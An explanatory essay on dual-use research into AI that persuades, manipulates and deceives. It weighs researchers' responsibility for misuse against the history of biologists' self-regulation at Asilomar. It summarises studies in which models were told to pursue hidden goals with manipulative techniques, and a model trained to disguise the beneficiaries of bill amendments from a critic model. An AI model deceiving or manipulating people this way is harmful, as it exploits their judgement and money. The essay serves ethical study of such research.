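# Dual-use research on AI that persuades, negotiates and deceives, and whether researchers police themselves

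## What dual-use research is, and why persuasive AI counts as an example

Dual-use research produces results that can be used to help or to harm. Nuclear physics and the study of dangerous viruses are familiar examples. Ethicists now also apply the term to research on language models, the software behind chatbots. Some of that research concerns systems that persuade, negotiate with or deceive people.

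Fundraising is a simple example of dual-use persuasion. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with either a professional canvasser or a language model, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The effect faded, and the researchers detected no difference when they offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. But persuasion doesn't have to last to produce a one-off donation or to carry out a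 one-off fraud.

A small charity that cannot afford canvassers could use this result immediately, and someone running a fake charity could do the same by changing only the payment link. Hackenburg and colleagues mention both cheap advocacy for small charities and scams that no longer need many human workers.

### Which research counts

"Dual use" began as a term in export control, where it still refers to goods with both civilian and military uses. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, distinguishes this from a much wider meaning, which covers anything people can use for good or bad purposes. The wider meaning suits persuasion better, but it covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that it includes a kitchen knife, and nobody blames the knife's maker for a stabbing. As one remedy, they consider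 requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use.

The US government has a narrower category for biology, called dual-use research of concern. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, defines this as life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The federal policies of 2012 and 2014 applied this definition to only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. Scientists still disagree about where to draw the boundary. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the vague wording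 of a new US policy would complicate matters.

Persuasive AI falls outside that legal category, which covers only the life sciences, but it could still meet the same tests. Grinbaum and Adomaitis find nothing in the underlying definition, from a 2004 US National Research Council report, that limits it to biology. They count "highly persuasive disinformation" among the digital counterparts of making a pathogen more harmful. Direct misapplication is easy to show, since swapping a payment link would be enough. Persuasive AI is clearly dual use, but whether it is also "of concern" depends on how much harm it does at scale. That is much less certain, and a £1 donation experiment is not enough to establish it.

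Foreseeable misuse is harmful use by others that a competent researcher could have predicted, whether or not anyone intended it. Scams with persuasive chatbots qualify, because the researchers predicted them in print. Hähnel argues that nobody can predict certain dual-use problems, which would not qualify.

Self-regulation means limits that researchers, their institutions or their companies set for themselves and enforce. External oversight is review or restriction by a body that can impose consequences and neither does the research nor gains from it. A public body is not necessarily external. An ethics committee at Oxford and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved the fundraising experiment. But the Institute also supported the work, and most of the authors belong to it, so neither approval was external. Some arrangements are harder to classify. The experiments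 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) were carried out under an internal review board at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but independent academics chair that board.

### Persuasion, manipulation, negotiation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the content is true or false. A canvasser who wins a donation by explaining what a vaccine costs has persuaded the donor.

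Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Suppose the canvasser learns that a donor has just lost a child, and says that another child will die tonight unless the payment goes through in five minutes. The pressure works because it leaves the donor no room to think. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, in contrast to rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. On their account, manipulation wrongs the listener even when it fails, and it may also leave the listener worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, instead emphasises that the manipulated person does not fully notice or understand the influence. The two accounts can classify the same case differently, such as when a donor knows that the canvasser is playing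 on guilt and pays anyway.

Negotiation is bargaining between parties who want different terms but need each other's agreement. For example, a landlord and a tenant negotiate when they trade offers until they settle on a rent. Each has a reason to hide the worst rent they would accept, which makes negotiation close to deception even when nobody lies.

Deception is intentionally causing someone to accept something false that the deceiver does not act on as true. Applying this to software is awkward, because people disagree about whether programs have beliefs or intentions at all. Francis Ward and three co-authors answered in 2023 with a definition that refers only to behaviour. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it for two agents, S and T, and a proposition φ. S deceives T about φ if:

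1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

"Believes" and "intentionally" have technical meanings here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it observes that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ was false. An experimenter can test for belief by changing a program's inputs and watching whether its behaviour changes. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if the outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. The agent passes the test for intention if another course would have suited it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed in advance.

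The three conditions don't require a false statement. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot tells a donor things about Save the Children that a fact-checker would confirm are all true, then offers a payment link that leads to the fraudster's account. Here φ is "my money will reach the charity". The donor acts on φ, which is false. The fraudster does not act on φ, and spends the money. The donor's decision was the intended outcome, because the fraudster would have had no reason to hold the conversation if the payment had been certain anyway.

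In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) automated something similar. One language model, acting as a lobbyist, drafted amendments to real bills from the US Congress to benefit a particular company without revealing which one. Another model, the critic, tried to pick the beneficiary from a list of 4 to 12 companies. In the researchers' example, the lobbyist replaces "cardiovascular diseases", the company's known business, with "regenerative medicines", which brings the same benefit but hides who gets it. The researchers counted every wrong guess as a successful deception, which is a loose standard, and the guesses came from a model rather than a person.

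Some researchers leave intention out of their definition of deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, includes any behaviour by an AI system that leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. By that definition, a sales chatbot that overstates a product in error and makes the sale would seem to have deceived the customer, while by Ward's it has made a mistake. The difference matters for responsibility because Starace and colleagues look for the intention in a system's design, which could make its designer responsible.

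Starace and colleagues also treat persuasion and deception as mutually exclusive. In their account, a persuader acts as though the claim is true and a deceiver does not. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot told to argue whichever side it is assigned. It is simpler to treat persuasion as the broader term and deception as one way of persuading.

### Harm to participants and harm from later use

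A persuasion study can harm its participants, who might lose money or go home with a false belief. It can also harm people who never heard of it if someone later uses the results, for example to persuade donors to give to a fake charity.

The fundraising experiment involved some of each harm, and they require different precautions. All participants were adults who gave informed consent, and the donors could lose at most a bonus they had just received. These precautions don't protect the fake charity's victims, but a decision about what to publish might. Hackenburg and colleagues released their data and 24 example conversations but withheld the remaining transcripts, under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute. They did so partly because transcripts often contain personal data, and partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts paired with a record of how much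 each conversation persuaded the listener.

Research ethics developed mostly around protecting participants. Its main instrument is the ethics review board, a committee that approves research on people in advance. In the United States, this is an institutional review board, or IRB. Under US federal rules, the board weighs risks to participants against expected benefits, and should not consider possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, addressed part of this gap in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It found that the regulations largely do not address foreseen harm to non-participants, and recommended that boards consider them anyway. Many of its examples are people close to the study, such as the sexual partner of a volunteer in a vaccine trial, but it also mentions communities that findings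 might stigmatise.

The committee suggested judging such risks by their probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity. The victim of a copycat fraud could argue strongly that the harm was foreseeable, but only weakly that the research was a close cause, because the loss also depended on a criminal's choice. Even this broader duty probably doesn't cover most harm from later use.

Protecting participants also makes later harm harder to estimate. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to know how much damage a manipulative model could do, but they could not justify causing real damage to find out. Instead, they measured low-level effects on beliefs and small decisions as an indicator of larger effects.

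### How persuasive AI differs from a pathogen

Much of biosafety depends on being able to lock a virus in a laboratory freezer. The persuasive system in the fundraising experiment consisted of a commercial model and some written instructions, which the researchers published word for word. Hähnel observes that this sort of knowledge crosses borders almost freely and that almost no form of control can contain it. Biology has a similar problem when a journal article gives away a method for altering a virus, and an AI company can retain some control by keeping a model on its own servers and cutting off customers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies.

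Developers also can't simply leave persuasion out of a model, because it isn't a separate component. Hackenburg and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions for fundraising, with no extra training, and the model relied on its general ability to explain things clearly and answer questions. Deception seems to emerge in a similar way. Starace and colleagues cite Thilo Hagendorff's finding that the ability to induce false beliefs appeared in advanced language models but was absent from earlier, weaker ones. There is therefore no obvious counterpart to a list of restricted agents like the 15 in the US policies. Special training can still add to the skill, which is why the withheld transcripts matter, but withholding them doesn't reduce the general ability.

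The harm would be spread thinly across many people. The model brought in 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did. If a fake charity could keep up that rate over a million conversations, using a chatbot instead of canvassers would bring it an extra £147,000, even if no victim lost more than a pound. Few people report losing a pound, so this harm would be harder to notice than an outbreak of disease, which fills hospitals. Akbulut and colleagues argue that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the erosion of public trust in information among the risks. Both sources describe what could happen, but neither measures it.

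Finally, researchers often have to build a persuasive system to measure how well it persuades. Biologists can study many pathogens found in nature, but people build every persuasive AI system. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note an exception in biology, gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. For example, laboratories created the first strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. In persuasion research, creating the ability being studied is closer to the norm. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. In one condition they told the model to pursue a hidden goal with specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it the goal without the techniques. They could not have measured the model's effect just by reading its output, because how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether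 people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

Dogra and colleagues then improved their lobbyist. Each time the critic identified the company, it explained how the company stood to gain, and the lobbyist used the explanation to plan a better disguise. The critic's success rate fell by 13.8 to 42.4 points, depending on the model. People worried about deceptive legislation and people who want to write it can both learn from this result.

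Starace and colleagues defend such work by arguing that designing a good detector requires understanding how deception works from the inside, and that researchers need a deceptive system to study for this. This is a fair argument for building one, but it doesn't establish how good at deceiving the system needs to be.

### Where anyone could intervene

Someone could intervene at several points between the idea for a study and a fraud that draws on it. The table lists these points and what happened at each in the fundraising experiment.

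| Stage | Who could act | The fundraising experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Funders | The UK AI Security Institute supported the work |
| Design | Researchers | They chose a strategy that had worked in earlier research |
| Experiment | Ethics review boards | Boards at Oxford and the Institute approved it |
| Publication | Researchers, institutions, journals | The researchers published the instructions and withheld most transcripts |
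| Release | AI developers | Anthropic supplied the model |
| Use | Developers, platforms, police | Anyone with access to a capable model can try the method |

The stages can happen in a different order, and different people may carry them out. The researchers here worked with a model that another organisation had built, so withholding their results would not have made the model unavailable. Holding back a publication also achieves little if another group soon publishes the same thing. Refusing to fund a study prevents the work only until someone else funds it, and it denies the benefit to the charity as well as the fraudster. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging platforms can block misuse at the stage of use by requiring accounts to verify who is behind them, which may keep a persuasive system from reaching its targets. Such a check could stop a fake charity's chatbot regardless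 of what research its owner had read.

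## When a researcher is responsible for what others do with the results

A fraudster who runs a fake charity is responsible for the money it takes. Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility also falls on the researchers whose method the fraudster used. Most of their arguments come from biology and weapons research, but they can also be tested on persuasion. Suppose a university team wants to make a chatbot better at raising money for charities by rewarding it for replies that lead people to give more. The team plans to publish its method so that any charity can use it, and knows that fake charities could too.

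### Responsibility for what a researcher can foresee

One simple view is that people are responsible only for what they intend. The philosopher John Mackie called this the straight rule of responsibility. It would clear the chatbot team, because nobody on the team wants to help a fraudster.

John Forge rejects the rule in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). He holds scientists responsible for what they foresee and for what they should have foreseen. He argues that scientists, like railway guards, have duties that come with their role. If a guard signals to the driver while a carriage door is open, he is to blame for any resulting injury, even if he didn't notice the door. A passenger who didn't notice it is not to blame, because checking doors isn't a passenger's job. Forge thinks looking ahead is part of a scientist's job because science affects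 people so profoundly. He concedes that Newton could not have known every application of gravitation. But grant applicants already list the benefits they expect, and Forge sees no reason why they couldn't list the harms as well.

Forge also says researchers must not do research that could cause harm unless they can justify it, and that only benefits that prevent harm count towards the justification. Money for vaccines would count, so the chatbot team could make a case, but a team training the same chatbot to sell shoes could not. Even if the charity team had a good case, Forge would want it to control its results tightly, perhaps by sharing them with trusted colleagues instead of publishing them.

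Forge's view is hard to apply to persuasion. His definition of dual use covers only research that could contribute to weapons, and he expects that including other harms would be more controversial. If the definition included persuasion, most research on language models would need a justification, because persuasion draws on a model's general abilities. Forge doesn't say how much prevented harm is enough to justify a project. He says the decision requires an assessment of costs and benefits, but how to make that assessment was the original difficulty.

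### Intending harm and enabling it

If researchers are responsible for what they foresee, it might seem not to matter what they intend. Suzanne Uniacke examines this in Rappert and Selgelid's collection through the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's explanation of why it can be permissible to kill an attacker in self-defence. Under the doctrine, a person may cause a bad effect that it would be wrong to intend, provided that:

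1. the act itself is good or at least neutral;
2. the person does not intend the bad effect;
3. the good effect comes directly from the act, and not from the bad effect;
4. the good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

The chatbot team easily meets most of the doctrine's conditions. Training a model isn't wrong in itself, the researchers don't want any fraud, and real charities can receive donations without it. If the team had collected its training data by tricking real donors, deception would have been its means of getting the result, which would be wrong under the doctrine however much money the charities raised. But nearly any honest researcher can avoid this. The remaining question is whether the benefit is important enough, and the doctrine includes no method for deciding that.

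Uniacke doesn't regard dual-use research as a typical case of double effect. In a typical case, a person's own act directly causes the harm, and the person is nearly certain it will follow. A researcher often can't tell how likely misuse is, because it depends on someone else's choice. Her closest example to dual-use research is a bartender, who can be almost certain that some customer will eventually drive home drunk.

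She proposes that people are accountable for what someone else does if they can reasonably foresee it and they provide the means or the opportunity. The chatbot team meets both conditions. Although this doesn't make the researchers as guilty as the fraudster, they must take the fraud seriously in deciding what to do and be able to justify their choice, and they have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent it. For example, they could let registered charities use the chatbot on the university's servers, and publish the method only if that didn't work.

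Her conditions are less helpful when the team contributes only a little to the harm. If its published method makes a fraudster's chatbot 1% more persuasive, the team has provided some means of fraud, but holding it accountable for everything the fraudster steals with the chatbot seems odd. To judge its share of responsibility, the team would need to know how much difference its work makes.

### An expected-value example

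Thomas Douglas, writing in the same collection, considers a way to work this out. The researcher lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds these up to get the option's expected value. The researcher then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

Douglas illustrates this with a project to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. He supposes a 50% chance that the project leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance that it leads to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500, and the expected number lost is 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000, so the scientist should not go ahead. To keep the example simple, Douglas assumes that nobody else would discover the method. He notes that in real cases someone else might, so the researcher has to compare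 two uncertain futures.

The chatbot team can't ignore this complication, because fraudsters already have other chatbots. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| *B*, the extra money that real charities would raise | £2 million |
| *p*, the probability that fraudsters use the method | 50% |
| *H*, what those fraudsters would steal | £20 million |
| *s*, the share of *H* that they would have stolen anyway | 90% |

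The expected value of publishing, compared with not publishing, is:

*B* − *p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) = £2 million − 0.5 × £20 million × 0.1 = £1 million

The team should publish, based on these numbers. The answer depends most on *s*. If misuse were certain, the expected harm would double to £2 million and the team would break even, so a mistake about the probability of misuse could not by itself make publishing a net loss. But the team also breaks even if *s* is 80% instead of 90%. It loses £3 million if *s* is 50% and £8 million if *s* is zero.

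The size of the theft matters too, and anything above £40 million would produce a loss. The team can start to estimate it from police and bank records of fraud, but nobody has a record of what would have happened without the team's paper. Even if the police found the paper on an arrested gang's computers, they couldn't tell whether the gang would otherwise have used an ordinary commercial chatbot and stolen almost as much.

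If the numbers were different, the team might need to worry more about the probability of misuse. That probability is no easier to estimate in advance. Hähnel considers the likelihood of unintended harm from AI technologies impossible, or almost impossible, to measure.

Douglas discusses several other objections to the method. The sums need a common unit, and pounds are a poor one, because a pound given to a charity doesn't make up for a pound taken from a pensioner. Researchers may overrate outcomes that favour themselves. Two options can have the same expected value even though only one risks a disaster, and many people would prefer the safer one. The method also gives the same weight to harm the team intends and harm it merely allows.

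Douglas leaves open whether these objections succeed, but argues that even if they do, expected value can still be useful as an imperfect guide, or as a default from which people must justify departures. He also suggests that an expert committee might do the calculation while individual scientists follow simpler rules. The chatbot example suggests a more modest use for the calculation. The team and its critics could agree on every other number and still disagree about publishing because of *s*, so they should look for evidence about *s*.

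### Taking precautions without good numbers

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, people often appeal to the precautionary principle. Steve Clarke shows in Rappert and Selgelid's collection that people use this name for at least three quite different rules.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A chatbot team following this rule would consider the risk of fraud even though nobody had measured it. The 1998 Wingspread Statement goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The team would then have to show that publishing was safe, instead of waiting for critics to show that it was dangerous. A 1994 declaration by a European conference on the seas stated that if the worst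 case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. Under this rule the team would not publish if it thought large-scale fraud serious enough, and the money for vaccines would make no difference.

Clarke objects mainly to the strongest rule. Not publishing also has a worst case, in which charities raise too little money and children die of diseases that a vaccine would have prevented, so a team that applied the rule consistently could neither publish nor refrain. Some defenders reply that the rule should apply only to risks above a certain size. Clarke answers that people usually turn to precaution when they don't know how large the risks are, so they can't tell where to put the threshold.

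He thinks people miss the contradiction because they look at one vivid risk at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. By one estimate, this caused 350 extra road deaths in three months, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four planes. Clarke worries that describing a choice as a dilemma makes this narrow focus worse, because it hides the other options. The chatbot team, for instance, could publish its results without the training method.

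The milder rules avoid the contradiction, but they don't settle much. Any careful weighing of harms and benefits should already count uncertain harms. Putting the burden of proof on the team helps only if someone says what would count as proof, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show a persuasive chatbot to be safe no matter who uses it.

### "The tool is neutral"

Researchers have several common replies to objections to such work. One is that a training method can't defraud anyone by itself. A fraudster has to decide to use it, and people don't usually blame a phone company for fraudsters' calls. Hähnel partly agrees, accepting that a technology can't itself perpetrate misuse.

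Seumas Miller, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's collection, also gives the defence some support. He proposes that people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to do great harm intentionally. But he considers it trivial to call a baseball bat dual use. People have always hit each other with solid objects, so the first bat gave attackers nothing new. Someone might say the same about persuasive chatbots, since people were running confidence tricks long before computers existed.

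This comparison is weak because a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at a time, while a human trickster can talk to only a few. Miller counts a means of harm as new if it differs in quantity or in kind. The chatbot team's method is also less neutral than a phone line. The team rewards the model for whatever makes people give, which is also what a fake charity wants, and not for getting the money to anyone in need. The defence is more convincing for researchers who improve a model's general ability to explain things, because they haven't selected for the skill that a fraudster needs.

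### "Someone else will build it"

Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* gives an example of this defence from July 2002, when Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, pointed out that someone else would supply the arms if Britain didn't. According to the article, even moral theories concerned only with consequences can't justify such reasoning. That seems too hasty. Charles Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, suggests that if nobody can prevent an injury, who should cause it may be an open question for a utilitarian. Douglas's method also takes account of what other people would do. In the chatbot example, the 90% share represents this defence, and without it publishing would cost £8 million on balance.

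But anyone who uses this defence has to apply it to the benefits as well. If another team would soon publish the same method, charities could get it from that team. Suppose that 90% of the £2 million in donations would therefore have come in anyway. The team would be adding only £0.2 million in donations and £1 million in theft, a net loss of £0.8 million. When the same share applies to both sides, the formula becomes:

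(1 − *s*) × (*B* − *p* × *H*)

A larger *s* now reduces the loss but can't turn it into a gain. The defence can change the decision only if fraudsters could get the method elsewhere more easily than charities could. That might be true, since a small charity may have nobody who can train a model, but the team would need to show it.

It also matters when someone else would build the tool. Koepsell (2010) imagines a scientist who has an idea for doubling the yield of a hydrogen bomb and realises that others will eventually have the same idea, but that may take years. If the chatbot team held back its method for two years, banks and messaging platforms would have that time to prepare.

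Miller describes a case that challenges the defence. Five men each stab a sixth man once, and he dies. No single stabbing was necessary to kill him, but each of the five is fully responsible for his death. The comparison is unfair to researchers in one respect, because the five men are attackers themselves. Miller accepts that scientists may have diminished responsibility when other people turn their research into weapons, but he adds that this doesn't necessarily mean they have none.

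Researchers who want to do the work may also be bad judges of whether others would do it. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits that for years he believed whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved. He attributes to each American AI company the claim that it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally, and he rejects that claim. He is writing about the loss of control over powerful AI systems, where the stakes are far higher than in fundraising. He grants that there are real reasons to stay at such a company, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. His letter doesn't show that any particular researcher is irreplaceable, but it is a good reason to ask someone outside the team to estimate *s*. If every team waits for the others to stop, a single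 researcher's restraint may achieve little without some agreement among the teams.

### "We need it to defend against it"

The physicist Leo Szilard had one of the best-known cases for this defence. According to Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, he worked from 1935 until 1942 to get research done on whether an atomic bomb was possible, because he feared that German scientists would make one for the Nazis. His fear grew when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. If an enemy is likely to have a weapon, refusing to study it could leave everyone else defenceless. Starace and colleagues argue similarly for studying deceptive systems in order to detect them. Miller's principle does not rule this out, since he thinks giving guns to the police is permissible.

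Forge would ask anyone who offers this defence for a weapon whether the weapon is really necessary, whether others will acquire it and use it for evil, and what the alternatives are. He finds it extremely hard to answer these questions in a way that supports making new weapons. A persuasion team could find them difficult too. If existing chatbots are manipulative enough to test a detector, nobody needs to train a more manipulative one. The team should be able to name a protection that requires the stronger model, and should be working on it. The charity team in the example can't use this defence, because it isn't protecting anyone from persuasion.

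A good reason to build something may not justify publishing it. Szilard urged the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish nuclear data, but Joliot-Curie published it anyway. Forge calls this irresponsible, although the data turned out to be wrong. The danger that justified the work can also disappear before it is finished. Germany surrendered before the atomic bomb was ready, and the United States dropped it on Japan.

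### What intent leaves out, and what it explains

All these arguments concern a decision a researcher makes at one point in time. In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (May 2026), the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones objects that ethical debate too often starts with researchers' intentions. He argues that risk arises as research circulates, because people elsewhere combine and adapt it in ways that are hard to predict. One of his examples is behavioural research, which can improve public health campaigns but can also help someone manipulate public opinion.

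The chatbot could pass from one user to another in the same way. A charity might hire a marketing firm to run it, and the firm might reuse it to sell expensive loans. The firm might then sell its software to a buyer it knows nothing about. Up to that point nobody has set out to defraud anyone, and the researchers may not have heard about any of it.

Williams-Jones concludes that researchers, institutions, funders and governments share responsibility, since none can oversee the whole process. He wants each to ask who can notice a risk and whether those people have the means to act, and he wants stronger oversight for greater risks. One proposal for research on deception similarly grades projects by what a system can do instead of what its makers intend.

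This is a fair criticism of an ethics review that stops once the researchers have explained their good intentions. It is less of a challenge to Forge and Uniacke, who already hold researchers responsible for harm they didn't intend. Williams-Jones also gives no rule for dividing the responsibility, so the university and the marketing firm could each blame the other. Forge's railway guard is a useful comparison here. The researchers can't follow their method everywhere, but they still have a duty to consider the misuse they could foresee when they published it. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* similarly argues that when research makes viruses more dangerous, it isn't enough for scientists to say that they didn't intend the misuse and that preventing it is someone else's job.

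Intent still matters for blame. A researcher who publishes carelessly and a fraudster who empties someone's bank account may both have contributed to the same loss, but few people would punish them equally. Hähnel points out that the law has a separate category, negligence, for researchers who disregard harm they should have foreseen. Williams-Jones himself complains that people use "dual use" as an accusation of recklessness, which discourages researchers from discussing risks at all. Reviewers who treated every risky project as a sign of bad character would also discourage that discussion.

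Intent also helps to predict what people will do next. If frauds begin to appear, a team that wanted to help charities has a reason to withdraw its chatbot, whereas thieves have a reason to look for a way around the bank's checks. Intent also helps to predict what people who ask for the method will do with it. The team can't know the intentions of everyone who reads a published paper, but before it shares the model privately with a charity, it can check that the charity exists and ask how it plans to use the model.

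## How biologists policed their own work

Biologists have twice agreed to pause research because it might harm other people. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in 2012 they paused work on making a bird flu virus spread more easily. Supporters of self-regulation cite both pauses as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves. Critics reply that the pauses were brief and partly meant to prevent outside intervention.

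### The alarm over recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. In the summer of 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave a talk in Sicily about joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, quotes Berg recalling that about eighty people sat up until midnight that evening, drinking beer and discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

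Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, raised the objection that changed Berg's plans. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Pollack worried that laboratory workers could be at risk if tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that also lives in the human gut. Berg hadn't planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he held off.

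In January 1973 he organised a meeting on laboratory safety at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Many of the people entering the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents and weren't used to a microbiologist's precautions. Some scientists resented having to learn them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told the meeting that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

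By that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the genes worked there. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and its president turned to Berg. The result was a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, signed by eleven scientists. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four requests:

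1. Scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment, those giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.
2. They should think carefully before putting any other animal DNA into bacteria.
3. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, should consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
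4. Scientists from around the world should meet early the next year to discuss what to do.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential and not demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or lost.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Universal compliance is hard to confirm because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but it is at least plausible because the pause was easy to keep. Only a few groups were doing such work, and every experiment that Berg and colleagues cited involved at least one person who signed the letter calling for the pause. The signatories were giving up only two types of experiment, and they knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the question.

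Biologists also had a selfish reason to be careful, since an escaped bacterium would probably infect their own staff first. A team that trains a persuasive chatbot has no such reason, because if a fake charity uses the chatbot to cheat people, the victims will be strangers.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

The letter started the moratorium in July 1974, and the second meeting at Asilomar, in February 1975, had to decide whether to end it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mistakenly credit the meeting with proposing the moratorium. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days they concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

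*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, a history of laboratory rules, gives the two principles biologists adopted. Scientists should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. This let people who disagreed about the danger agree on a procedure. Those who thought an experiment harmless could run it with weaker barriers if others accepted the estimate, and those who thought it dangerous could insist on stronger barriers instead of a ban.

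An NIH committee turned the recommendations into guidelines, which NIH issued in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment from P1 to P4, a type of scale some researchers now want to copy for AI. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P3 meant keeping the whole laboratory at negative air pressure, and P4 meant airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The guidelines also set levels of biological containment. At the lowest level, scientists had to use a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that was unlikely to settle in the human bowel. At the next level, they had to use a weakened strain, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At the top level, this had to be checked by feeding the bacteria to animals.

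All these measures address accidents. Berg and colleagues wrote about bacteria spreading unpredictably among people, plants and animals, but never mentioned that someone might make a harmful organism on purpose. Deliberate misuse was also off the agenda at Asilomar, and the two principles would do little to prevent it. An airlock can't stop someone from repeating a published method elsewhere, and an attacker can choose a strain that hasn't been weakened.

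This makes Asilomar a weaker precedent for dual-use research than its fame suggests. The scientists showed that they could guard against their own carelessness, but they didn't attempt the harder task of deciding which results other people should have.

### Whether Asilomar worked

The case for the scientists is good on its own terms. They raised the alarm before anyone had shown harm and before most of the worrying experiments had taken place. They argued in front of reporters and accepted delays to their own work. The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, so that scientists could relax the rules as they gained experience. Within a few years, scientists had learned that the dangers were minimal. The National Library of Medicine calls the guidelines an effective way to avoid problems while leaving researchers as free as possible.

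But if the dangers were minimal, the guidelines can't have done much to prevent a disaster. The episode shows that scientists will stop for a few months when they are unsure, but not that they would give up research that was truly dangerous and valuable to their careers, because they turned out not to have to.

It is also doubtful how much of this was self-regulation. The 1974 pause was, but from 1976 NIH, a government agency, could withhold money from laboratories that ignored its guidelines, and it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Still, NIH was not a complete outsider, since its purpose was to advance the research it was regulating, and scientists were already used to taking guidance from its committees. A company that paid for its own work could ignore the guidelines, because they were a condition of NIH support.

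Critics who think the scientists were heading off outside control can point out that federal, state and local legislators proposed various legal controls on recombinant DNA during the 1970s, but none of the federal proposals became law. By then the scientists had a working system to offer as an alternative. They had also framed the problem as one of containment, which made it a technical question for people like themselves. The National Library of Medicine reports that their efforts did much to calm public concern, and critics could object to that very effect.

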